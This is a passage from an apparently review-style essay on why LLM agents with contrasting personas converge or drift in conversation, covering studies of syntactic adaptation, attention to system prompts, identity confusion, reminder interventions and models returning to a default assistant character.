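Suppose the poetic agent uses a rule in the second half of its conversation with the hesitant agent. The researchers checked whether the hesitant agent had used that rule in the first half, and whether a speaker in the first half of a randomly chosen, unrelated conversation had used it. If the agents had ignored each other, the hesitant agent and the unrelated speaker would be equally likely to have used the rule, once the analysis allows for how common the rule is and how many different rules each speaker used.

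The partner was more likely than a stranger to have used the rule. In a logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, the difference in log-odds was 0.198. When the researchers ran the same analysis on 650 human telephone calls from the Switchboard collection, the difference was 0.228. For a rule of average frequency, the published coefficients imply that the chance of finding it in the first half is about 14% for the partner and about 12% for a stranger. In the telephone calls, the chances are about 6% and 5%.

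Both effects are small. The agents slightly shifted each other's grammar but did not come close to exchanging styles. The two figures may also be less similar than they look, because GPT-4o's has a margin of error of about 0.11 in either direction. GPT-4o might adapt only half as much as people do, or somewhat more than they do.

### Why the comparison with strangers matters

This test is strong because the rival explanations apply equally to partners and strangers. All the agents were GPT-4o and discussed the same question, which would make an agent's grammar as similar to a stranger's as to a partner's. If every agent had drifted back towards GPT-4o's default way of writing, its later sentences would have resembled the strangers' earlier ones as much as the partner's. And because each persona talked with all the others, an agent's partners were not, on the whole, more like it than the strangers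 were.

An agent's repetition of its own earlier sentences couldn't produce the effect either, because the researchers counted only rules that the other speaker had used. This was a sensible change to the older method they were following, since models condition on their own previous messages and people have verbal habits. The effect also remained, at 0.173, when they put back the very common and very rare rules they had left out.

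A shared topic could still explain some of the similarity in syntax. Two agents that have both started talking about breakfast with their families may need similar sentences to do so, while an agent they haven't talked to may need different ones to discuss finishing work on time. The researchers reduced this problem by removing structures whose words were identical, but they acknowledge that word choice affects syntax to some extent.

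Kandra, Demberg and Koller then looked at how the similarity develops. They chose a pair of personas with a moderate initial difference, generated 520 conversations between them on the same question, and kept 506. One persona was "smooth and reassuring" and the other was "analytical and precise", which resembles the pairing of the creative and analytical agents. For each 200-word section of the conversations, they measured how much the two personas differed in how often they used each grammatical rule. The difference fell throughout the conversation, fastest at the beginning and then at a fairly steady rate.

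The second analysis includes no comparison with agents that never talked to each other, so it may not show the process that produced the first test's result. The difference between the personas would have fallen in the same way if both had drifted towards GPT-4o's ordinary prose, with the reassuring one losing its gentle pauses and the analytical one relaxing its tidy sentences. It might also have fallen because conversations about good days tend to end in similar pleasantries.

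Attribution is harder still because the researchers added up each persona's rules across all 506 conversations before comparing the two personas. If one pair of agents had settled on short questions and another on long lists, each pair would have converged on its own style, but these styles would largely cancel out in the totals. The totals mainly show shifts that the reassuring agents, or the analytical ones, had in common across hundreds of conversations. Such a shift could be accommodation to the other persona's typical style, or it could be drift.

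Conversations of the same length between two reassuring agents, and between two analytical ones, would help separate these possibilities. The researchers had each agent talk to itself ten times, but used those conversations to measure how different the personas were at the start. The first test provides good evidence that partners influence each other, and the second shows the difference between two personas falling steadily, but nobody knows how much of that fall is due to the influence.

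### Do models adapt more than people do?

If models learned to accommodate by imitating human conversation, they should do it about as much as people do. Blevins and colleagues tested this on 16 versions of the open models Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They took human dialogues from three collections (everyday conversations written for learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews) and had a model take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn. This let them compare the model's reply with what the person had said at the same point.

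Sixteen models and three collections gave 48 comparisons for each measure. The models' replies matched the length of the previous message significantly better than the human replies did in 62.5% of the comparisons, and they reused significantly more of its words in 79.2%. The figure was 35.4% for proper nouns and ranged from about 10% to 56% for categories of function words, such as articles and negations.

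Some of this excess may come from the models' own habits and have little to do with adaptation. Blevins and colleagues found that the largest Llama model used too few quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many", whether or not the previous speaker had used one. Only 27% of the human utterances contained a quantifier, so a model that seldom uses them will match most messages by default. Habits can also make a model look less accommodating than it is. The largest Gemma chatbot used so many conjunctions that it matched its partner less well than a person would.

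Models trained only to predict text converged more than versions trained further as assistants, which are the kind people actually use as agents. The assistant versions were often closer to the human level of convergence, though they repeated proper nouns more than the others did.

In the 2026 study, Blevins turned to real conversations, using WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A directional score of 0.068 means that speakers are nearly seven percentage points more likely than usual to use a feature when the message they are answering contains it. The table gives the average scores for English.

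| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| User to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, everyday conversation | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People to each other, technical support | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

ChatGPT adapted about twice as much as its users did in function words and three times as much in nouns, and it adapted more than its users in all eight languages that Blevins studied. The result for nouns is weaker evidence of accommodation, because an answer to a question about a contract will repeat some of its nouns just by staying on topic. Function words are better evidence because speakers choose them with little regard to topic, although the biggest difference, for negations (0.213 against 0.081), could also come from answering the content of a question.

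These figures suggest that two models talking to each other would converge faster than two people, since both would adapt at the higher rate. They do not prove it, because the users in WildChat were people with requests and the model had no opposing persona to maintain.

The rate of adaptation also did not rise consistently as the conversations went on. Blevins tested for a trend over successive turns in 32 cases, one for each combination of language, speaker and kind of word. Ten trends were significant at the 5% level, when one or two would be expected by chance, but some were increases and others decreases. In Russian, both the users and ChatGPT adapted their function words more over time, and in Portuguese both adapted them less. Since small adjustments add up, a flat rate is compatible with the steady fall that Kandra, Demberg and Koller saw in GPT-4o, but it counts against the idea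 that agents become more responsive to each other as a conversation goes on. Blevins notes one conflicting result, from a study by Chen and colleagues of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, in which users' personal pronouns grew progressively more like those of their own partner.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much less convergence between people and models. Their paper, *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, measured how complex each speaker's sentences were, for instance by the distance between grammatically linked words. They divided each dialogue into eight phases and counted it as convergent if the gap in complexity between the speakers was smaller at the end than at the start and had fallen at least twice along the way. To see how often this happens by chance, they shuffled the turns within each dialogue and counted again.

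When Germans explained a board game to each other, 76% of the dialogues converged on the main measure, compared with 48% after shuffling. In 7,850 English dialogues between people and chatbots, 41% converged, compared with 47% after shuffling. The German chatbot dialogues showed no convergence either. The researchers report convergence in four of their five human collections, but the evidence is strong in only two. In each of the other two, only one of the four measures passed, in one case at a lenient threshold of 10%.

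The fifth human collection, in which one person guides another along a route on a map, showed no convergence in complexity. But the psycholinguists David Reitter and Johanna Moore had earlier studied the same collection, using the method that Kandra, Demberg and Koller adapted, and found that speakers reuse each other's grammatical rules. Speakers can evidently borrow each other's constructions without their sentences becoming equally complex. The lack of convergence in complexity between people and chatbots is therefore compatible with two agents reusing each other's grammatical rules.

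Wang and colleagues did find that the speakers in the chatbot dialogues grew more alike, in both English and German, when they used a more flexible method. This method compares all four measures at once and can match one speaker's longer links with the other's more deeply nested sentences. The German result disappeared when the researchers left out the shorter dialogues, and it is hard to say what this sort of similarity would look like to a reader.

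Shuffling turns is also a narrower test than comparing partners with strangers. It shows whether the gap between two speakers closes over time, but the gap would also close if each speaker drifted towards a common style for separate reasons. This may have happened with the board-game explainers and their listeners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explainers simplified their sentences to make the rules easier to grasp, while the listeners began to ask more complex questions.

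### Similar output does not show a similar mechanism

Kandra, Demberg and Koller called what they found "adaptation" rather than "alignment" or "priming", because those two words suggest something about the human mind. By "alignment" they meant deliberate cooperation of the kind Brennan and Clark describe, and they considered the word inappropriate because GPT-4o has no explicit model of its partner's language and makes no conscious decision to coordinate with it. (Pickering and Garrod use "alignment" for an automatic process, which can make the two papers confusing to read together.) "Priming" seemed closer, but psychologists usually assume that its effect on human speech is short-lived, while GPT-4o adapted over a whole conversation. The researchers suggest that the model does something similar to priming with a much better memory, since the exact words of the conversation stay in its context.

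This caution weakens some versions of the accommodation view more than others. In Pickering and Garrod's account, speakers usually don't need a model of each other, so GPT-4o's lack of one doesn't undermine the comparison. That lack is more of a problem for accommodation theory, in which speakers adapt because they want something. But human accommodation may depend less on motives than that theory implies. Users in WildChat adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, and Blevins suggests that largely unconscious processes take over once a partner's language is coherent enough, whether or not the partner is human. Giles and Gardikiotis consider it an open question whether people accommodate to machines because they like them, identify with them or fear them.

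Blevins and colleagues propose instead that models may have learned to converge from essays and novels as much as from conversations. Models train on complete documents, many of them by a single author whose style stays fairly consistent throughout. A model that learns to continue documents will therefore learn to match the style of the preceding text. This would explain why models often match their context more closely than people do, and why the versions without assistant training tend to match it most closely.

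Whether convergence comes from learned human accommodation or from a tendency to keep a document consistent matters for agents with opposed personas. People who dislike each other often avoid matching each other's way of speaking, so a model that had learned human accommodation would let a hostile character stay hostile or become more so. A model that was only keeping a document consistent would make the hostile and friendly characters more alike anyway. That would make simulated quarrels less realistic, and the argument that adaptation is part of playing a persona well would fail.

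Human experiments suggest a way to tell accommodation from simple matching of the text in context. Pickering and Garrod report that two speakers who took turns describing cards to a third person, and only overheard each other, primed each other less than speakers in direct conversation. If an agent is just matching the text in its context, it should copy a message it overhears as readily as one addressed to it. There is already some evidence that models distinguish between the speakers in their context. Blevins and colleagues had a model replace one speaker in a human conversation and compared its first reply with each of the earlier turns. On most measures, the reply resembled the replaced speaker's turns more than the other speaker's, as the human replies did. An agent's own earlier messages may therefore help it keep its persona rather than drift toward its partner's, though Blevins and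 colleagues leave open whether models keep the roles apart when they have no human speaker to imitate.

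## The view that the partner's text outweighs the persona prompt

A persona prompt is usually a few sentences long, and a conversation soon grows to many times its length. If a model just continues the text in its context, its style should depend less on the persona and more on the partner's writing as the conversation goes on. Two agents with contrasting personas would then converge because they are reading almost the same words. This would happen even if they had no tendency to adjust to another speaker, so a long newspaper article pasted into the context should change an agent's style in much the same way as a partner does.

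The creative and analytical agents partly exchanged styles, which fits this view well because each had just read a long story in the opposite style. The small effect that Kandra, Demberg and Koller found in GPT-4o also fits, because each agent had its partner's sentences in its context but not the stranger's.

Longer dialogues are less straightforward, because an agent's own messages accumulate as fast as its partner's. Suppose that B's system prompt is 200 words long and every message is 100 words long. When B is about to reply, its context contains the following:

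| Round | B's system prompt | A's messages | B's own earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| 8 | 12% | 47% | 41% |

A's messages never make up more than half of what B reads. The prompt's share shrinks mostly because B's own earlier messages accumulate, and those ought to express B's persona. So word counts alone can't explain why B would end up sounding like A. Either the model gives A's words more weight than their number would suggest, or B's messages express the persona less clearly than the prompt describes it. The second problem could get worse over time, because any message B writes that sounds like A becomes part of the text B reads before writing the next one.

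### Two chatbots with different instructions

The main evidence for this view comes from conversations that Li and colleagues ran between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a chatbot Meta released in 2023. They wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds: a character to play, a language to speak, a format for answers, facts to remember, and a way of answering multiple-choice questions. They drew 200 random pairs of prompts and used their probe questions to score the agents from 0 to 1 in each of the eight rounds.

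On average, the agents followed their own instructions less and less over the eight rounds. When the researchers used the partner's probe question instead, the agents' scores for following the partner's instruction gradually rose. GPT-3.5 kept to its instructions better in the same test, but its score still fell by 10%.

The rise in the second score is the more important result here, because an agent was exposed to its partner's instruction only through the partner's messages. But part of the rise may reflect chatbots' usual manner, which tends to be upbeat. One instruction was to respond with lots of joy, and it was tested by asking the agent about its most disappointing experience. An agent that stopped following its own instruction and returned to its usual manner might score higher on joy without any influence from its partner. Such a return is much less likely to explain why an agent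 began to answer English questions in French. The published average combines all five kinds of instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from cases like the French one.

Li and colleagues also tested agents whose partner had no system prompt and so talked in the model's default manner. They write that doing so "rules out the possibility that this could contribute" to the drift, but they don't make clear what "this" refers to. They probably mean that the agents drifted anyway, so the partner's instruction was not the cause. If so, an agent can lose its persona in conversation with any partner, and a partner's contrasting persona affects only what the agent becomes instead.

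### Where the model's attention goes

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. Models process text as tokens, or words and parts of words. Before the model chooses the next token, many units called attention heads work in parallel, each giving every earlier token a weight. The weights in each head add up to 1. The system prompt's share of attention in a head is the sum of the weights on the prompt's tokens. If that sum is 0.2, the other 0.8 goes to the conversation.

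In the attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, the prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the agent was writing a reply and dropped sharply between replies, when a message from the partner had arrived. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would have equaled its fraction of the text and fallen a little with every new token, whoever wrote it. If the plotted pattern were general, the partner's text would draw much more attention away from the prompt than the agent's own text does, an imbalance that word counts don't show.

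Li and colleagues used a geometric argument to explain the pattern. A model represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. They proved, for a simplified model, that if the prompt's tokens lie within a narrow cone, the tokens the model then generates stay close to that cone. A partner's tokens can come from outside the cone and widen it, so that the prompt occupies a smaller part of it.

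The argument is suggestive, but its assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of a real conversation. The simplified model leaves out standard components, and one of the proofs treats the partner's words as random directions. That proof guarantees only that the cone will fill the whole space after about four outside tokens per dimension. For a model with 8,192 dimensions, like the one in the conversations, that is more than 32,000 tokens, about eight times Llama 2's context window.

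The measurement was also narrow, covering one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations, whereas the drift results came from the 70-billion-parameter version. In the 7B model, training with human feedback increased the share of attention on the system prompt but did not prevent the decline.

Researchers working on other models have reported similar declines. *Style Amnesia* (2025) covers spoken-language models that stop following an instruction about how to speak. When one of these models was told to speak slowly, it gave the instruction 8.55% of its attention in the first turn, 1.70% in the second and 0.59% in the fourth. The model also followed the instruction less well as the conversation went on.

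Researchers agree less about whose words are responsible. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) describes attention to the prompt falling as a model generates a long text by itself. *Rhea* (2025) likewise reports that the model's own repetitive output crowds out the user's instructions, and also blames early errors that spread and a gradual shift of focus towards the latest topic. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the level stretches in attention that Li and colleagues saw within each reply.

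*RefuteBench 2.0* (2025) reports that models focused mainly on the system prompt and the most recent text, and neglected the text in between. The paper examined one random case per task and took the highest attention score across all layers and heads. By that measure, a prompt scores high even if only one head attends to it strongly. Many models also attend heavily to the first token of any text, whatever that token is, so a high score at the beginning does not necessarily mean that the model is using the instruction.

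### Giving the prompt more attention

Attention to the prompt and obedience to it fell together, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. They therefore devised a way to increase the prompt's share of attention while the model is running, which they call split-softmax. If the system prompt's share is π, the method replaces it with π^k, where k is a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter chooses:

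- the weight of each token in the system prompt is multiplied by π^k / π
- the weight of every other token is multiplied by (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

If the prompt's share is 0.2 and k = 0.5, its new share is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.447. Each token in the prompt gets 2.24 times its former weight, and the conversation's share falls from 0.8 to 0.553. Smaller shares grow by a larger factor, so a share of 0.02 rises to 0.141, about seven times its original value. Setting k to 1 leaves the shares unchanged.

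The researchers compared split-softmax with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before some of the partner's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three can damage the model's general abilities, so the researchers measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and compared the methods at equal losses of accuracy. They used five system prompts, which made 20 ordered pairs.

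For a given loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the agents at least as faithful to their instructions as the other methods. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but much less well afterwards. Early in the conversation, split-softmax worked better than repeating the prompt, but later it worked worse.

These results are good evidence that a model follows its prompt more closely when it attends to the prompt more, but weaker evidence that falling attention caused the drift, because strengthening an instruction might help regardless of what had weakened it. The timing also fits the attention explanation a little poorly. Split-softmax gives its strongest boost when the prompt's share of attention is smallest, so one might expect it to do best late in the conversation, but that is when repeating the prompt overtook it. How recently the model has read the instruction may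 matter, as well as how much attention the instruction receives.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran a more controlled test on much smaller models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and measured how much the model's internal states still differed. Because the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens read since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. If α is 0.6, a passage ten times as long reduces the difference to about a quarter.

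Two unrelated sentences faded at the same rate as two sentences that differed by a single word. If personas behave the same way, making them more extreme would strengthen their initial effect but not make it last longer.

When Xiang increased attention to the prompt to compensate for the growing text, the fading stopped or reversed. This supports the view that attention is a cause of the fading inside the model, although the prompts were ordinary sentences and the later text was not a conversation. Xiang also tried the boost on instructions in multi-turn conversations, and adherence tended to improve. A boost that grew with the text worked no better than a constant one of the same average strength, so Xiang concludes that the benefit came from the extra attention itself. The boost also made models repeat the instruction in their replies, which would be a problem for a persona meant to show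 its character without stating it.

### A theorem about two agents reading the same text

Xiang also proved a theorem that comes close to a mathematical version of the view. Suppose that two copies of a model receive different prompts and then read exactly the same text. Under certain technical conditions, the difference between their final internal states is at most

C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

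where P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers in the model, t is the length of the shared text and C is a constant that depends on the model. As t grows, the division by t eventually outweighs the logarithm, so the limit on the difference falls towards zero. The copies' predictions for the next token then become almost identical too.

This result doesn't show that opposed agents must converge in practice, even though both read the same conversation, because the constant is very large. In a trained model with 160 million parameters, the limit becomes informative only when the text is more than ten million times as long as the prompt. In real models, the prompt loses its influence much sooner than that, for reasons the theorem doesn't capture.

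Paired agents read the same words, but A's copy should mark A's messages as its own, and B's copy should mark B's. The theorem also does not cover two texts that differ in this way throughout.

Xiang also found that a prompt can remain visible in a model's text after the prompt's trace inside the model has faded. For instance, the language of the original prompt was still recognisable in text that the model had generated freely. A persona could survive in the same way through an agent's earlier messages, as long as the agent could tell which messages were its own.

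### Older chatbots that mistook themselves for their partners

Dialogue models were already confusing their identity with their partner's before today's chatbots appeared. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, in a text-based fantasy game where each player has a character. Playing a guest who had just met a thief, the model said, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!" In another conversation, it played a kitchen helper talking to a hunter and called itself "a poor hunter".

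People had 100 conversations with each version of the model and marked the messages in which it mistook its identity. The basic version did so in 6.45% of its messages, and at least once in 35% of conversations. Human players did so in 1.34% of messages.

BlenderBot could read only the last 128 tokens, so the description of its character soon dropped out of its context. Extending the context to 1,024 tokens kept the whole description in view but didn't solve the problem. The model made mistakes in 7.35% of messages and 38% of conversations, an increase over the shorter context that is small enough to be chance. This fits the idea that a persona competes with the conversation for influence over the model's replies, because the longer context also brought back more of the partner's messages.

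Shuster and colleagues had more success when they added a step in which the model attended again to the description of the characters and setting, separately from the conversation, before choosing each word. This reduced mistakes to 4.00% of messages. The step did not help if the model also reread the conversation. On an automatic measure of how often replies suited the character, the long-context model scored 88.4% without the step, 91.8% when it reread only the description and 88.3% when it reread both.

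This step resembled the later split-softmax, but Shuster and colleagues built the extra attention into the model's training. They got the lowest rate of mistakes, 2.23%, by combining the step with a classifier that chose the most suitable of several candidate replies.

One of their failed remedies was to train a model to identify the character that should be speaking as well as to write the reply. It named the right character about 87% of the time, but people still found mistaken identity in 10% of its messages. The information was available inside the model but did not reliably affect what it wrote.

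### Changing the labels without changing the words

Chat models process a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's, and they are trained to write the assistant's messages. When two models talk to each other, a carelessly written script may give both of them the same labelled transcript. One agent's own messages will then be labelled as the user's and its partner's as the assistant's, so it may continue in the wrong role.

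In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) compared a standard labelled conversation history with one rewritten from the viewpoint of the agent about to speak. The rewritten version marked each message as the agent's own or its partner's, but kept the same words in the same order. In each conversation of up to 20 messages, a client with a detailed persona brought a problem to a responder. Luo and Laban tested all nine client-responder pairings of three models, using 50 personas and three conversations per persona.

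Two people then read conversations and looked for echoing. With the standard history, they found it in the following percentages of conversations:

| Client's model | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the rewritten history, they found none in any of the nine pairings. A judge model flagged between 3% and 24% of those conversations, but its rates were still lower than before in eight of the nine pairings.

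If the amount of partner text alone caused echoing, new labels should have made little difference. Agents seem to echo their partners most readily when they can't tell clearly which words are their own. The table also shows large differences between models in similar conversations. GPT-4o-mini echoed in more than half of the conversations regardless of its partner, while Qwen-Plus did so in a third or fewer.

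Labels are unlikely to explain the drift in Li and colleagues' study, which describes formatting each agent's input from that agent's own perspective, with the partner in the user's position. Luo and Laban's other results also suggest that echoing and gradual drift are partly separate problems. They asked each client about its values, how it copes with stress and its motivation, and used embeddings to compare its answers with those it gave before the conversation. The rewritten history reduced drift significantly in eight of nine comparisons, but the reductions were small, ranging from 0.006 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2.

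Even the echoing may not be pure imitation of the partner. In Luo and Laban's example, a client who is worried about money asks the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" and later says, "I'm here for you." Luo and Laban interpret this as the client mirroring the responder, but the responder's instructions were to talk like an ordinary person, without life coaching or a therapeutic tone. The client sounded more like a typical AI assistant than like the partner described in those instructions. Luo and Laban list assistant training as a possible cause, along with confusing labels and a feedback loop in which each agent picks up the other's slips.

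### Reminding an agent of its persona

If a persona fades because the prompt is far back in a long text, repeating the prompt just before a reply should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. The 1,200 conversations each had 14 messages from the student and 14 from the friend.

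After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's latest behaviour on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Some agents received a two-sentence reminder to follow their persona, and others received the full persona description again. A third group received two to four sentences of corrections from a monitoring model, which compared each agent's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start. The last column shows the rate of decline from the second rating onwards, compared with agents that received none of these.

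| What the agent received | Average first score | Average last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full persona | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Specific corrections | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All three methods slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The ranges cover two schedules for giving agents the reminders and the full persona, one at three fixed points and the other whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting level. The second schedule worked no better overall.

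The benefit of repeating the persona was brief. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points between ratings when the agent received its full persona in that interval, and fell by 5.19 points when it did not. The second figure includes the steep initial fall before any intervention. The researchers removed each reminder from the context after a single reply, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if copies of the persona accumulated as the conversation grew.

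The improvement after each repetition fits the view that recent text has a strong influence. But an agent that had just been shown its whole persona again did not return to its original behaviour, at least as measured over its next two replies. A few sentences about particular behaviours had more effect than the full description, which suggests that the amount of persona text is not the main factor. Leins and colleagues think an agent may retain its persona and still fail to work out how to express it in the current situation.

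The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit of the specific corrections. The monitoring model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so its corrections may have raised agents' scores without making them more convincing characters. It also had recent messages and detailed ratings, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from that of the shorter, more specific wording.

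The friend in these conversations was a neutral listener with no opposing persona. The study therefore shows which reminders slow persona drift, but not whether they would stop two agents with contrasting personas from converging.

### Where the view falls short

At least some models can still recall the instructions they fail to follow, contrary to the simplest version of the view, which is that agents forget them. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could repeat earlier instructions accurately, word for word in 61% of cases, but often failed to follow them. In a task where the model had to keep some information private, it attended mostly to a later request for a detailed answer. The newer text outweighed the earlier instruction, even though the model could still access it. Similarly, BlenderBot could name its character and still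 spoke as someone else.

Another possible objection is that drift doesn't always keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in both artificial rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level it settled at. This rules out a version of the view in which every new message adds the same amount of drift. It is less of a problem for a version in which drift depends on the prompt's share of the text, because that share falls more slowly as the conversation goes on. In the example of the 200-word prompt, it falls by 27 percentage points between the first and second rounds, but by less than two between the seventh and eighth.

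The students with ADHD symptoms, by contrast, were still drifting after 28 messages. Leins and colleagues suggest that in a task-based conversation, the partner's requests may keep reminding the agent of its goal, whereas the friend never mentioned the student's assigned symptoms. If so, the partner's text can help maintain a persona as well as weaken it.

The differences between models are harder to explain from the text alone. GPT-3.5 kept to its instructions better than Llama 2 in the same test, and GPT-4o-mini echoed far more often than Qwen-Plus. A supporter of the view could plausibly say that models weigh old and new text differently, but that explanation depends on how developers trained each model as well as on the text.

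The most serious gap in this view is the direction of drift. If an agent only continues the text in its context, it should move towards its partner. Yet the students lost most of their symptoms while talking to a neutral listener, and Llama 2 apparently drifted from its instructions even when its partner had none. The listener's calm questions might have drawn the students towards a calm style, but half of the conversation was the students' own messages, which showed plenty of symptoms at first. A model that only continued its context would probably have kept showing them. Ko and Geiping suggest that when no human takes part, a model's character may settle into whatever its training reinforced most. Two agents could then become alike because each returned to the same habits, regardless of what the other had written.

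## The view that both agents return to the model's default character

Even without an assigned persona, a chatbot is usually polite, helpful and even-tempered, because its developers trained it to reply as a good assistant would. A persona prompt may override this default character only temporarily. If so, two agents with opposed personas but the same underlying model would both drift back to it, and could become alike without imitating each other.

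If both agents return to the model's default character, an agent should lose its persona as easily with a neutral partner as with an opposed one, and a persona that resembles the default should last longer than one that clashes with it. Two agents that run on different models should not converge, because each model has its own default. Li and colleagues saw drift in chatbots whose partner had no system prompt, which fits this explanation.

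The results for the creative and analytical agents support this view only in part. After writing alone, the analytical agents described themselves as more open and conscientious, as they would if they were returning to a default assistant character. But a return to the same default should have removed the difference in emotional vocabulary between the two groups, and it can't explain why that difference reversed.

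### What remains when the persona prompt is missing

The plainest case of a return to the default involved only one persona. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated Paul, a personal agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through Discord. A scheduled program also sent it automatic check-in messages. In February 2026, the agent answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. The software supplied the persona prompt only when a session began. On later turns, the model could still read the conversation, including its own messages as Paul, but not the prompt.

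Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. With the persona prompt present on every turn, none of 20 sessions went wrong, and neither had any of 46 earlier tests. Without the prompt, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong. The agent spoke of Paul as a third party, failed to recognise that it was talking to its user, or answered a human message with the code meant for check-ins. One check-in was enough to cause the fault, and having 15 did not make it more likely.

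Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of them who was talking, only one answered as Paul. The rest identified themselves primarily as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the prompt answered as Paul.

The case is only a partial guide to paired agents. Deleting a prompt is much more drastic than letting it become a small part of a long conversation, and the agents in most persona experiments keep their prompts throughout. The software's own system prompt also remained in place and identified the agent as Claude, so the agent may have taken its name from there as well as from its training. And when the last exchange before the deletion was a lively conversation with a person, none of 20 agents lost their persona on the next turn.

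Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw a more gradual return, in which personas' Big Five scores moved towards those of the same model without a persona. *MASCOT* (2026), which proposes a training method for teams of companion agents, similarly says that existing agents "revert to generic, homogenized assistant behaviors". The method made the agents' personas more consistent, but this result does not show what had been weakening them.

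### The default character inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a reviewer or a ghost, and also as itself. As a model writes, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers that represents its current state. Lu and colleagues averaged these numbers for each character and for the model's ordinary answers, then subtracted the average across all characters from the ordinary average. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. The further along it a model's state lies, the more the model is behaving as its usual assistant self.

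Pushing a model's state away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt other identities. Qwen, playing a debugger, said its name was Alex Carter and mentioned a decade of experience, when normally it would have introduced itself as Qwen. Pushing the state toward the assistant end made models less likely to go along with personas designed to extract harmful answers. In models trained only to predict text, the same push encourages helpful human characters such as consultants and therapists. The default character can therefore be measured inside these models, and assistant training seems to build on characters that were already there.

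A model may not return to its default character. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with a model that had no system prompt. The tested model stayed close to its default character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The researchers conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default.

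The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. This looks more like a strong influence from recent text than a steady drift towards one character. Two agents helping each other with a spreadsheet might both end up sounding like assistants, but two agents discussing grief might both move away from the default and converge on a different character. Lu and colleagues found evidence of a default character, but they did not track pairs with opposed personas and so did not show that such agents return to it.

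It also suggests that opposed personas start at unequal distances from the default. In these models, traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious lie near the assistant end, while flippant, bitter and mercurial lie far from it. If a calm agent and a bitter one both drifted back to the default, the bitter one would change more, and an observer could easily think it was adapting to the calm one. Despite its name, Frisch and Giulianelli's analytical persona was antagonistic and unconscientious, which probably put it further from an assistant's character than the creative persona was. It was also the one whose questionnaire answers changed.

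### Disagreeable characters soften

In *PsyPlay*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of characters in dialogue. They took combinations of Big Five traits from real people's questionnaires, built characters around them, and had GPT-3.5 play two characters discussing an everyday problem in messages of up to 30 words. GPT-3.5 then judged from each dialogue whether a character was high or low on a trait. Human annotators agreed with its judgments in 88% of the cases they checked.

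The characters displayed socially desirable traits, such as agreeableness and emotional stability, in 90.71% of cases, and undesirable traits in 61.57%. As the dialogues grew longer, the desirable traits became easier to recognise and the undesirable ones harder. In one example, the slightly neurotic Edward admits at first that he is prone to nerves, but ends up positive and composed after talking to the highly conscientious Henry.

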